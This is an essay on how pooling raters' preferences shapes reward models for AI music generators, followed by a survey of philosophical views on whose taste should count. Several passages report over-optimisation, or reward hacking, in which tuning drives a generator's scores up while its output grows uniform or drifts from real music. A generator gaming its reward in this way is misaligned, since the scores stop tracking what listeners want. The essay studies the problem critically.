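Suppose a prompt asks for wedding music, and the generator answers it equally often in style X and style Y. In a group that makes up 70% of raters, people prefer X to Y nine times in ten. In the other 30%, people prefer Y to X nine times in ten. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the share of choices that go to X is:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

If X wins 66% of the pooled comparisons with Y, the Bradley–Terry model gives X a lead of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66 points. If the developer fitted a separate model to each group, X would lead by 2.2 points in the majority and Y would lead by 2.2 points in the minority.

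The table shows the output of the ideal tuned generator under the pooled score, depending on β, the weight on the KL penalty.

| β | Output in style X | Output in style Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

With β at 0.1, about one song in 760 is Y. Someone from the minority who made five songs a day would wait about five months for one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak KL penalty, such narrowing can be the best possible result under the objective, so it can happen even when training works correctly.

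The usual accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. A scorer that always picks X predicts 90% of the majority's votes and 10% of the minority's, or 66% of all votes. A developer might be satisfied with that, since MusicRL's reward model reached only 60%. A scorer given each rater's group could reach 90% for everyone, but the developer can only discover this by recording who made each choice.

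A 66% share, like the low agreement in MusicRL, doesn't show whether tastes conflict. If everybody mildly preferred X, each listener would lose only a little variety when the model was tuned strongly towards it. The developer could check this by asking each rater to judge several pairs of X and Y, since people with firm tastes would mostly keep choosing the same style.

Some developers pool even earlier, by having several people judge each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen raters, X would win 73% of these votes, and with a large panel almost all of them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on chatbots in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxic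 output about 53% more than training on majority votes. The study measured toxicity rather than musical taste, and another AI model scored the results, but the gap is large enough that discarding minority votes looks like a poor default.

Listeners also differ on more than one quality at a time. If 70% share the majority taste in rhythm, 70% in singing and 70% in production, and the three are unrelated, only 34% of listeners are in the majority on all three. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that a chatbot user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets answers that are wrong for them in all three ways.

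A listener can avoid part of the problem by asking for Y by name, because the reward model takes the prompt into account. But the same raters also judge which of two Y clips is better, and 70% of them prefer X. If they favour the Y clips that sound most like X, tuning will make the model's Y sound more like X, even for people who asked for Y.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what pooling does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's taste is hidden context if the data is anonymous. So is the question the rater had in mind, such as whether the clip fits the prompt or is enjoyable.

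Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it could determine whether a poorer student can afford college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices still learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

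The same can happen with the wedding music. Suppose people in the majority would rate their enjoyment of X at 6 out of 10 and Y at 5, while people in the minority would rate X at 2 and Y at 9. Average enjoyment is 4.8 for X and 6.2 for Y, yet listeners still choose X 66% of the time. A preference pair records which clip a person chose but not how much more they liked it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank clips correctly by average enjoyment from such choices, however many it has.

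The Bradley–Terry model recovers the order of the clips' Borda counts. The proof of this result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the clips. A clip's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another clip, named after a voting rule that gives candidates credit for every rival they outrank. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other training objectives correspond to other voting rules.

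When there are only two styles, the one chosen more often gets the higher score, but with more than two, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose the developer adds styles Z and W. The majority ranks the four styles X, Y, Z, W, and the minority ranks them Y, Z, W, X. As before, people choose the style their group ranks higher nine times in ten.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Against W | Average |
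|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | – | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Y wins | 34% | – | 90% | 90% | 71% |
| Z wins | 34% | 10% | – | 90% | 45% |
| W wins | 34% | 10% | 10% | – | 18% |

Y now gets the highest score, although nobody's taste has changed and listeners still prefer X to Y by almost two to one. This happens because both groups prefer Y to Z and W, while the minority ranks X last. Pooling therefore doesn't always favour the majority's first choice, and the developer's selection of clips can determine which style scores highest.

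Raters can exploit this too. If fans of X voted for Z and W over Y, against their real preference, X would return to the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooling gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid workers with no stake in the result have little reason to do so, but fans voting on a public website might.

Pooling also gives little extra weight to strong preferences. If minority listeners chose Y 99% of the time instead of 90%, their own score gap would more than double, but X's share of the pooled choices would fall only from 66% to 63%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this effect mathematically as a reweighting that discounts users with strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because a system that catered to the most extreme raters could be dangerous. The danger is smaller in music, but one listener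 who hates accordions still shouldn't necessarily outweigh three who like them.

Response times may provide some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) found that differences in taste kept the error of a method using only choices from falling below a certain level, while a method that also used response times avoided this limit. Music would complicate the measurement, since raters have to play both clips before deciding, and some will listen longer for pleasure.

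### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each clip a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the probability of a choice is:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large spread moves the probability towards 50%, even if one clip has a much higher mean.

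The model can learn the spread without knowing who the raters are. In the example with four styles, X wins 66% of the time against strong and weak rivals alike. No set of single scores can produce that pattern, because X would then win more often against weaker rivals. Giving X a large spread comes much closer to the pattern, because X then wins almost every comparison in one group of raters and loses almost every comparison in the other.

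The researchers measure hidden context across a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested it on chatbot answers that some raters had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two datasets without labels. A music developer could run the same check by fitting the model to raters from one community, then to raters from several communities together.

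The spread can also affect which outputs score highest. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of these prompts. In a second version of the method, the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which cut this to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

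This caution suits safety better than music. Ranking clips by the low end of their scores penalises anything that divides listeners, so a style that everyone finds tolerable could rank above both X and Y. That may be right for a wedding with guests from both groups, but a person listening alone would get tolerable music instead of the style they prefer.

The method also treats the scores of the two clips in a pair as independent, so it can reveal that X and Y both divide listeners, but not that the people who love X are the ones who dislike Y. To learn that, the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person or group.

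### Music too rare to reward

A minority's votes can help a style only if the generator sometimes produces it, because the reward model only scores music that the generator makes.

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) tuned a small piano generator over 200 rounds of 64 clips each, or 12,800 clips in total. If a style makes up one in 100,000 of a generator's clips, there is an 88% chance that a run of this length won't include it. In that case, even a very large reward for the style would have no effect.

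*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model that must produce a sequence of tokens and is rewarded only if the whole sequence is correct. The number of scored attempts it needs is inversely proportional to the original model's chance of success. If the original model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, which for a song can be thousands of tokens.

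Experiments with language models fit this account. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach an 8-billion-parameter model various kinds of physics problem. The model learned all ten kinds that it had answered correctly more than 10% of the time before training, but only six of the 32 that it had answered correctly less than 0.5% of the time. More training and a different reward didn't remove the limit.

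A music clip can be partly right, so tuning might move a generator toward soukous in small steps. If the generator makes pop with a guitar line that slightly resembles soukous, the reward model could give higher scores to the clips with the closest resemblance. This would only work if the reward model had learned from raters who noticed the resemblance and liked it. Adding soukous recordings to the training corpus is a more reliable remedy.

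### A scorer that favours pop

SongEval, the collection of song ratings by 16 trained annotators, comes with a scorer that other researchers use to evaluate and tune generators. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the scorer learned to recognise good songs or partly to recognise pop.

The researchers started with the 2,399 songs in the training data. They averaged the ratings for SongEval's five qualities because every pair of qualities had a correlation above 0.95.

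| Genre | Songs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1,131 | 3.50 |
| Country | 106 | 3.43 |
| World | 16 | 3.23 |
| Rock | 253 | 3.17 |
| Electronic | 106 | 3.03 |
| Hip-hop | 287 | 2.90 |
| Blues | 70 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 262 | 2.73 |
| Others | 101 | 2.65 |
| Jazz | 67 | 2.44 |

Pop makes up 47% of the songs and has the highest average rating. Otherwise, a genre's average rating doesn't closely track its number of songs. For example, country has far fewer songs than hip-hop but a much higher average. The 16 world music songs averaged higher than classical and jazz. SongEval counted 228 songs as world music, so Zhang's team must have sorted the songs differently. If they sorted by sound, most of the prompts for world music produced songs in other genres.

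Next, the researchers ran the scorer on real recordings from two collections, MTG-Jamendo and M6, taking equal numbers from each of ten genres. In MTG-Jamendo, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. They also trained a separate network to distinguish pop from other music and used its output to measure how close each track was to pop. Closeness to pop had a rank correlation with the SongEval score of 0.81 in MTG-Jamendo and 0.88 in M6, so ranking the tracks by their resemblance to pop would give much the same order as ranking them by supposed aesthetic quality.

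The researchers then compared the scorer with human choices from CMI-Pref and retrained it to reduce the bias. The new training objective put extra weight on the songs with the largest errors and penalized differences between a genre's average error and the overall average. The table shows how often pop won against four other genres.

| Pop against | Human choices | Original scorer | Retrained scorer |
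|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 46% | 62% | 46% |
| Rock | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| Classical | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| Hip-hop | 83% | 82% | 80% |

The annotators preferred pop to three of the four other genres. The original scorer exaggerated their preference for pop over rock and classical music, and reversed their slight preference for jazz over pop.

Retraining raised overall accuracy from 0.687 to 0.715 and lowered both correlations with closeness to pop, one from 0.88 to 0.68 and the other from 0.81 to 0.62. It also corrected the comparison with jazz but slightly worsened the exaggeration against rock and classical music. Accuracy rose more for pairs within one genre (from 0.669 to 0.703) than for pairs from different genres (from 0.713 to 0.735). A preference for pop can't determine which of two pop songs scores higher, so some of the improvement probably came from better learning in general.

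The results also depend on whose choices serve as the standard. When the AI model Qwen3-Omni labelled the pairs, it chose pop over jazz only 25% of the time. Measured against those choices, the original scorer's bias towards pop looks much larger, and retraining hardly reduced it.

### Is quality independent of genre?

Zhang and colleagues assume that once we know the features of a song that affect its quality, knowing its genre doesn't further help predict how people would rate it. This can be true even if some genres have better songs than others, but it requires a common idea of quality that applies across genres, and there are reasons to doubt that one exists.

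A steady beat helps dance music but can ruin an alap, and distortion spoils a lullaby but is part of the appeal of industrial music. If the features that make a song good differ by genre, a scorer should take genre into account rather than judge jazz by pop's standards, and training it to ignore genre could make it worse.

The low ratings for jazz may also be partly deserved. SongEval's songs came from AI generators, which may have made worse jazz than pop. The tests on real recordings reduce this concern, but they depend on the pop and jazz tracks in each collection being about equally good, which is hard to establish without asking listeners. And if listeners like pop more, a reward model that learns this has learned their preferences correctly. The comparison with CMI-Pref is the strongest evidence of bias because it needs none of these assumptions. It shows that the scorer favoured pop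 more than a group of human listeners did.

Even that doesn't prove cultural bias. Jazz, rock, classical music and hip-hop all have large Western audiences, and pop comes from Seoul and Lagos as well as Los Angeles. A scorer could rate pop from every country too highly, or treat all genres equally while preferring piano tuning in each. To demonstrate cultural bias, researchers would have to show that the scorer predicts one group's choices less well than another's when people from different musical backgrounds judge the same clips, and Zhang and colleagues had no such data.

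*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also pools human judgements, combining four sources (Music Arena, MusicPrefs, AIME and SongEval) into one reward model. When the model scored MTG-Jamendo, tracks tagged "happy", "folk" and "jazz" ranked near the top, and those tagged "industrial" and "experimental" ranked near the bottom. SongEval's scorer, by contrast, scored jazz far below pop in a sample from the same collection. Jazz fans would therefore be served very differently depending on which scorer a developer used.

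TuneJury also contains much hidden context. AIME supplied 12,480 of its 17,554 training pairs, or 71%, so AIME's crowdworkers had the most influence. The raters also answered different questions. MusicPrefs raters never saw the prompts, Music Arena's users voted on clips they had requested, and SongEval's annotators rated whole songs one at a time. Kim and colleagues turned SongEval's ratings into pairs by matching songs whose averages differed by at least half a point. The model has no input for which source a choice came from.

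### When tuning goes too far

Over-optimisation occurs when tuning continues to raise the score after the music has stopped improving, or while it gets worse. MusicRL's team encountered this when it trained too long on the user reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising a reward without a KL penalty makes a model's output collapse towards whatever scores highest.

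Jonason and colleagues tuned their piano generator both moderately and to an extreme, using the "content enjoyment" score from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics as the reward. The moderate tuning ran for 200 rounds with a KL penalty. Afterward, the generator played more notes, left fewer pauses and varied its loudness more. Fourteen researchers from a European computer science department rated its clips 1.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10.

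When Jonason and colleagues removed the penalty and continued for 1,000 rounds, the scores rose further but the clips became much more alike. Many clips had already scored higher than recordings by professional pianists after the moderate tuning, which the team sensibly sees as a weakness of the score. It covers only ten seconds at a time, and Meta didn't disclose the cultural background of its raters. A pianist who builds tension with long silences would be at a disadvantage.

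*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports a similar problem in a system that improvises chords to a live melody. Tuning made the chords fit better but also made them less varied. Adding a second reward, from a network trained to distinguish the system's output from real music, restored the variety without spoiling the harmony.

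Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury by using its scores to choose training clips for a music generator. The generator made 900 clips for 100 prompts, and the team trained it on the 90 with the highest scores. They did this three times. They also measured how far the output was from a reference collection of 706 real tracks.

| Stage | Average TuneJury score | Distance from real tracks |
|---|---|---|
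| Before tuning | −0.26 | 1.76 |
| After round 1 | −0.10 | 2.05 |
| After round 2 | −0.22 | 2.59 |
| After round 3 | −0.43 | 2.74 |

The first round raised the score, but the music drifted somewhat from the real tracks. By the third round, the music had drifted much further and scored lower than before tuning began. Kim and colleagues suggest that each round started from a narrower range of music and could not widen it again.

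The team also used TuneJury to adjust the random noise from which two other generators start, and only one of them drifted. The output of TangoFlux, which began with very low scores, improved greatly and moved closer to the real tracks. SAO-small started with better scores, but its output gained less and moved further away. Tuning on a pooled score may therefore be most useful when the music still has obvious problems.

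No listeners judged the results of these tests. Distance from the reference tracks is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a generator could move away from them by making more music from a tradition that the collection lacks.

A reward model based on one person's choices would also be vulnerable to over-optimisation, but pooling affects which listeners lose the most variety. As the generator's range narrows, it will tend to keep music with high pooled scores, and listeners who share the taste those scores favour may hardly notice the change.

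### The case for pooling

Pooling averages out noise. Raters misclick, lose concentration or are in the wrong mood for a ballad, and a model that treated each choice as a true preference would learn these accidents. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices give the same ranking as average enjoyment under certain conditions. The main one is that individual departures from the average must be independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every clip. Random lapses of attention roughly satisfy this condition, but it fails when half the raters love a style and half can't stand it.

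Pooling also needs less data. If a developer has 1,000 independent judgements of styles X and Y, the pooled share for X has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the developer divides those judgements evenly among 50 communities, each has only 20 and a margin of about 21 points, so many of the apparent differences between communities would be due to chance. A pooled estimate may be closer to a small community's real taste than an estimate from its own few judgements, provided that its taste isn't too unusual.

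Finally, people dislike many of the same things. When Kim and colleagues added increasing amounts of white noise to eight clips of real music, TuneJury's average score fell steadily from −0.10 to −2.62. Cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, which causes harsh distortion, had a similar effect. Their model also predicted choices from sources it hadn't learned from. It predicted 62.5% of AIME's choices when trained without AIME, compared with 67.4% when AIME was included, so it could learn most of what it could predict about those raters from other people.

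This defence is strongest for faults that almost nobody wants, such as a song that breaks off halfway through a word. A developer could use a pooled score to remove those clips and rely on it less for choosing between styles. The developer would still need to be careful, because industrial music, which often uses noise and distortion on purpose, was among the styles that TuneJury scored lowest.

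## Is there a standard of taste that settles whose judgement counts?

A pooled score gives every choice equal weight, whether the rater has followed industrial music for 20 years or is hearing it for the first time. Many people would trust the long-time fan more to judge which of two industrial tracks is better. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether such trust is justified and how far it extends.

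### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), started from two beliefs that most people hold at once. They believe that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's feeling about a work can be wrong, but also that some comparisons have a right answer. Hume thought that calling the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

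Hume reconciled the two by comparing beauty to colour. Colour may exist only in our perception, but we still say that an object's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight. Similarly, he argued, certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to please people, and someone who doesn't enjoy them usually lacks perception, experience or attention. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few people without these defects, whom he called true judges.

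Hume's true judge has delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The judge also needs practice with that kind of art and with the particular work. Hume thought a first encounter brought a "flutter or hurry of thought", and that some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon grow dull. CMI-Pref's raters, who often stopped a clip early, would not have met this requirement. Comparing better and worse works gives the judge a sense of proportion, and good sense helps them understand how the parts serve the whole. The judge must also be free of prejudice, which includes being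 able to imagine themselves in the artist's intended audience, even one in another country or century.

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* points out that Hume offers the general rules of art as a second standard alongside the joint verdict. For Hume, these rules only summarise what has pleased people, so a rule that conflicts with their pleasure must be dropped. He wrote of supposed faults in a poem, "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults." If people who know ragas enjoy a "wandering" alap, Hume would have to remove "wandering" from CMI-Pref's list of faults, at least for ragas.

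Hume's test of time is a way to identify great works without first finding good judges. Fashion and envy can distort a reputation for a while, but Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Paris and London 2,000 years later. Even a careful critic's judgement can fail the test. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but far more people read Bunyan today. The test also can't be applied to music that an AI has just generated.

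Hume considered some disagreements blameless. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, and people respond more warmly to the customs of their own country. He thought no standard could settle these differences, but that a critic who condemns every style but one is making a mistake. So Hume's judges could say that one jazz recording is better than another, but they couldn't tell a pop fan to prefer jazz.

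### Finding the judges

Critics often object that Hume's account is circular. Good works are the ones that true judges approve, but we seem to need to know which works are good before we can recognise those judges. Hume anticipated this objection and replied that whether someone has the qualities of a true judge is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

This works well for delicacy. A developer could play raters 20 pairs of clips from raga performances, after moving one note in one clip of each pair. The moved note would show which raters were right, as the key in the barrel did. Someone guessing would have only about a 2% chance of identifying the altered clip in 15 or more pairs.

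Practice and comparison are harder to test this way, because they help only if the judge has spent time with suitable works. Hume says the best way to confirm someone's delicacy is to use model works that nations and ages have agreed on, which brings back part of the circularity. His own examples were almost all European. He dismissed the Koran as absurd and wrote that the coarsest painting would win the highest admiration of "a peasant or Indian". A panel could have all the practice and comparison he asked for without knowing anything about ragas.

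In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) defends Hume's ideal critics by comparing them to judges in certain common-law traditions. The comparison suggests that some circularity may be tolerable, because common-law judges rely on precedents set by earlier judges but can distinguish or overturn a bad precedent when a new case exposes its flaws.

### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Jerrold Levinson, an American philosopher who defends a version of Hume's view, thinks it faces a more serious problem than the circle. In a 2002 paper subtitled "The Real Problem", he asked why someone who isn't an ideal critic, as true judges are now called, should care what ideal critics enjoy. If a listener is happy with the music they have, the experts' greater pleasure in something else may seem irrelevant.

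For Levinson, ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, works that have stood the test of time. According to *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013), he thinks an artwork's value is its capacity to give such critics experiences worth having for their own sake. Their preference for a work is therefore evidence that it has more to offer, including to an ordinary listener who is willing to learn. In *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, the essayist mjzenz builds on Levinson by treating the standard as a way to predict which works will bring us the most pleasure. This makes the critics' authority easier to test, since a listener can follow their advice for a while and see whether it brings more pleasure.

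The prediction may fail for a particular person. In *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, Kieran (2008) argues that we are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of ourselves would respond to a work. Our character and life history affect what we appreciate, and refining our taste would also change our character.

Following the critics might also mean losing some individuality. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines Oliver, who loves Radiohead, is fairly indifferent to Mozart and dislikes Celine Dion. An ideal critic called Oscar offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world if he perfects his taste. Oliver is tempted, but fears losing his connection to the music he loves. Levinson had already worried that perfect critics would all have the same preferences and so lose their individuality. He answered that they could still choose differently among equally good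 works, and that their memories would give them different experiences of the same piece. When Riggle criticised these answers, Levinson (2013), in his *Reply to Nicholas Riggle*, accepted that they had weaknesses but suggested that the original problem might be less serious than it seemed.

Riggle agrees that uniqueness isn't the real issue, and asks what exactly would be wrong if everybody sincerely loved the same songs. He thinks Oliver's attachment to particular works matters more, because these works are part of how Oliver understands his life. This objection has more force against a service that tunes its only generator on ideal critics' choices than against a critic who recommends Mozart. Oliver can listen to Mozart and keep Radiohead, but the service might make it harder for him to get the kind of music he loves, whether or not he wanted to change.

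### A demand that nobody can prove

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), distinguished finding something agreeable from finding it beautiful, two kinds of liking that look identical in a preference pair. Someone who calls wine from the Canary Islands agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable "to me". Kant says the same about preferring the sound of wind instruments to strings, and thinks it foolish to argue over who is right. But a person who calls a concert beautiful demands that everyone else take the same delight in it, and Kant says it would be ridiculous to call it "beautiful for me".

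The speaker may make this demand while knowing that most people will disagree, and can't prove them wrong. If a poem doesn't please a reader, Kant writes, neither a hundred people's praise nor a famous critic's rules can force the reader to find it beautiful. The reader would sooner conclude that the rules were mistaken. Other people's disapproval can properly make us suspicious of our own judgement, but we have to listen again and decide for ourselves, and "a collection of votes" can't establish that something is beautiful.

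Kant argues that a private feeling of pleasure can justify demanding everyone's agreement because the pleasure comes from imagination and understanding working together freely, without any concept fixing the result. Everyone needs both faculties to know anything, so everyone should be capable of the pleasure.

*Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste* describes a well-known dilemma for this argument. If having these faculties is enough to produce the pleasure, everything we experience should seem beautiful. If something more is needed, sharing the faculties doesn't show that everyone should feel the pleasure. The paper replies that, strictly speaking, one version of Kant's argument avoids the dilemma because it includes a premise he doesn't use elsewhere. This defence is narrow, and the variation in how people hear chords and rhythms gives further reason to doubt that listeners bring the same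 mental faculties to every piece.

Kant's distinction between the agreeable and the beautiful is useful even if his proof fails. A MusicRL user who gave a trophy to one of two clips was probably reporting which one they found more agreeable, without demanding that anyone else agree. Kant also describes a host who can please every guest. We say such a host has taste, but the host's rules are generalisations from experience and hold only for the most part. A developer who fits a reward model to users' choices is learning the host's skill. That skill may be exactly what the users want, but it gives the developer no grounds for calling the winning clips more beautiful.

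### The badly tuned raga

Listeners can also misjudge a piece because they hear it as the wrong kind of thing. The American philosopher Kendall Walton argued this in "Categories of Art" (1970), and *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) sets out the steps of his argument. A feature is standard for a category if it helps to make a work a member of that category. Flatness is standard for paintings, so we hardly notice it. We look for expression in variable features, such as a painting's colours. A contra-standard feature, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tends to exclude a work from the category.

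Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs that share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but bulge in different ways. The flatness of Picasso's version would be its most striking feature to these people. We find the picture violent and dynamic, but they might find it "cold, stark, lifeless", as Walton writes in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020).

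In Darbari Kanada, a North Indian raga, the singer slowly swings the third note of the scale around a pitch lower than the nearest note on a piano. A listener who hears the performance as pop expects piano pitches, so the singer seems unable to hold the note. The piece may also seem unfinished, because the opening has no beat and there are no chord changes. For someone who hears it as Darbari, the swing and the lack of chords are both standard, and what matters is how the singer shapes the swing. If a generator "corrected" the note by holding it steady on the piano pitch, this listener would hear a mistake.

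Walton denied that both hearings are equally good. He gave four considerations that help to identify the correct category:

- the work has many of the category's standard features;
- the work is better when people perceive it in that category;
- the artist intended or expected people to perceive it that way;
- the artist's society recognised the category.

All four favour hearing the performance as Darbari. Daniel Nathan objected in 1973 that the first consideration is usually enough, and that critics don't need to know the artist's intentions. Walton replied that a work fits countless absurd categories equally well, and that only intention and social recognition rule them out. Stravinsky's song *The Owl and the Pussy-Cat*, for example, belongs to a category defined partly by having major seconds as the first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals.

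Nick Zangwill raised a different objection, that categories may only set the scale on which we measure. A carved seal may be dynamic "for a Minoan seal" without being very dynamic compared with other seals, and how dynamic it actually is doesn't depend on how we classify it. This is plausible for liveliness or loudness but less so for intonation, because pop and Darbari have different target pitches. The same note can be in tune in one and out of tune in the other, so no single scale covers both.

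A generated clip is harder to place in a category because no artist sang it. Savčić argues that pictures by AICAN, an image generator whose makers trained it to avoid established styles, have no correct category, since they lack an artist's intention and a recognised genre. A clip generated from the prompt "raga Darbari Kanada" is easier to place, because the category exists and the user's request can reasonably stand in for the artist's intention. A prompt for "something beautiful with a sitar" leaves the category much more open.

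Walton's argument supports relying on competent judges, but not on one universal panel. In a symposium introduced by Dan Cavedon-Taylor's *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020), the philosopher Madeleine Ransom explains how people acquire this competence. Repeated exposure to examples changes what they perceive, much as birdwatchers come to see differences that others miss. Knowing facts about a category is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a developer can't turn a pop listener into a judge of Darbari by telling them what the clip is. Ransom adds that exposure to a biased sample of examples can skew a person's judgement. Someone who knows ragas only from film soundtracks may confidently misjudge a concert performance.

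A person can become competent in several categories, but has to learn each one. A master of Darbari has no special authority on industrial music, and Walton's account gives no basis for ranking one above the other. Experts can also misjudge new styles. Ransom notes that critics judged the first fauvist paintings by impressionist standards. A developer testing a mixture of raga and techno may find that no one yet has the right training to judge it.

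### Taste as social distinction

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that philosophers had overlooked how trained taste benefits the people who have it. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of about 1,200 people in 1960s France to relate taste to occupation and education. University teachers and artists often chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite works, while manual workers were more likely to choose the *Blue Danube* waltz.

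Bourdieu argued that educated families and schools pass on cultural capital, the knowledge and manners that mark a person as cultivated. It helps people get jobs and respect. The detached attention to form that Kant associated with beauty comes more easily to people with money and free time. When they call their own taste good taste, their social position looks earned. Hume's requirements of practice and comparison would favour the same people.

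A judgement's social origin doesn't make it false. A listener may have learned to recognise Darbari's low third at an expensive school and still be right about how it should be pitched. Bourdieu could accept this and ask why schools teach that skill, and why it earns more respect than knowing which wedding band will fill a dance floor. His findings from France also may not apply everywhere. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern reported in 1996 that high-status Americans increasingly liked many kinds of music, including popular ones, although broad taste can itself become a sign of status.

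Bourdieu's account gives developers a reason to record raters' education and occupation as well as their country. Raters chosen for musical training, like SongEval's, may share a class background, which could partly explain why they agree.

### Value without a standard

The American literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith went further in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). She argued that a work's value always depends on the needs, history and circumstances of particular people, much as a price depends on a market. She objected that Hume can explain away any disagreement by finding a defect in whoever disagrees, so no amount of disagreement could count against his theory. She was also unpersuaded by the test of time, because once a work has an early reputation, teachers assign it and artists imitate it, so it helps to form the taste by which later generations judge it.

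The Music Lab results give her some support, because early luck helped decide which songs became hits. But the best songs rarely did badly, which also gives Hume some support.

Judgements can be more or less useful to a particular person even if none is valid for everyone. Smith therefore rejected the common objection that relativism makes every judgement as good as every other, and Ogilby equal to Milton, and called this inference the Egalitarian Fallacy. A clip that turns to static halfway through is worse for almost every listener and purpose. Hume might answer that "almost every listener" is close to what he meant by a standard, and for glaring faults the two views would lead a developer to do much the same thing. They differ on the Darbari clip, where Smith would ask who wants it and what for.

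### What relativism tells a designer

No design lets a relativist developer avoid favouring some people's taste. Giving raters equal votes tends to favour the largest group, and without preference learning, the training recordings determine which tastes the model favours. Even a service that learned each person's taste would need a default for new users.

Relativism gives no reason to prefer one of these options over another. Ducasse held in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed* that choosing a standard is ultimately an expression of personal preference, and the same would apply to a developer choosing raters. A relativist can support giving everyone an equal vote, but this is a moral principle that needs an argument about fairness, because variation in taste doesn't establish it.

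Still, a developer who accepts relativism can't justify a panel by saying that its members know what good music is. The developer has to say whom the music is good for and for what purpose. "MusicRL is better" would become "experienced listeners who read English fluently preferred MusicRL's clips", which makes it easier to notice which listeners were left out.

### Choosing the raters

The table shows which arguments support each way of choosing raters, and where those arguments give out.

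| Raters | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of experts | Hume's joint verdict, and Levinson's claim that critics' preferences point to more rewarding works | Few people have enough practice in every kind of music |
| Experts within each tradition | Walton's categories, and Hume's own requirement of practice | They can't rank traditions, and may misjudge new or mixed styles |
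| All listeners equally | A principle of fairness, or Kant's host who wants to please all the guests | The largest group can outvote people who know the music better |
| Each listener for themselves | Kant on the agreeable, Hume on blameless differences, and Smith on value for particular people | A listener can't notice errors in music they don't know |

A developer can use different raters for different questions. Listeners are the best source on which of two pop songs they would like to hear again. People who know the raga Darbari are the right judges of whether a clip is a competent example of it, and polling a million people who don't know it would mostly measure how much the clip resembles something else. If Hume and Walton are right, experts deserve more weight on the second question, but neither argument gives them more weight on the first.

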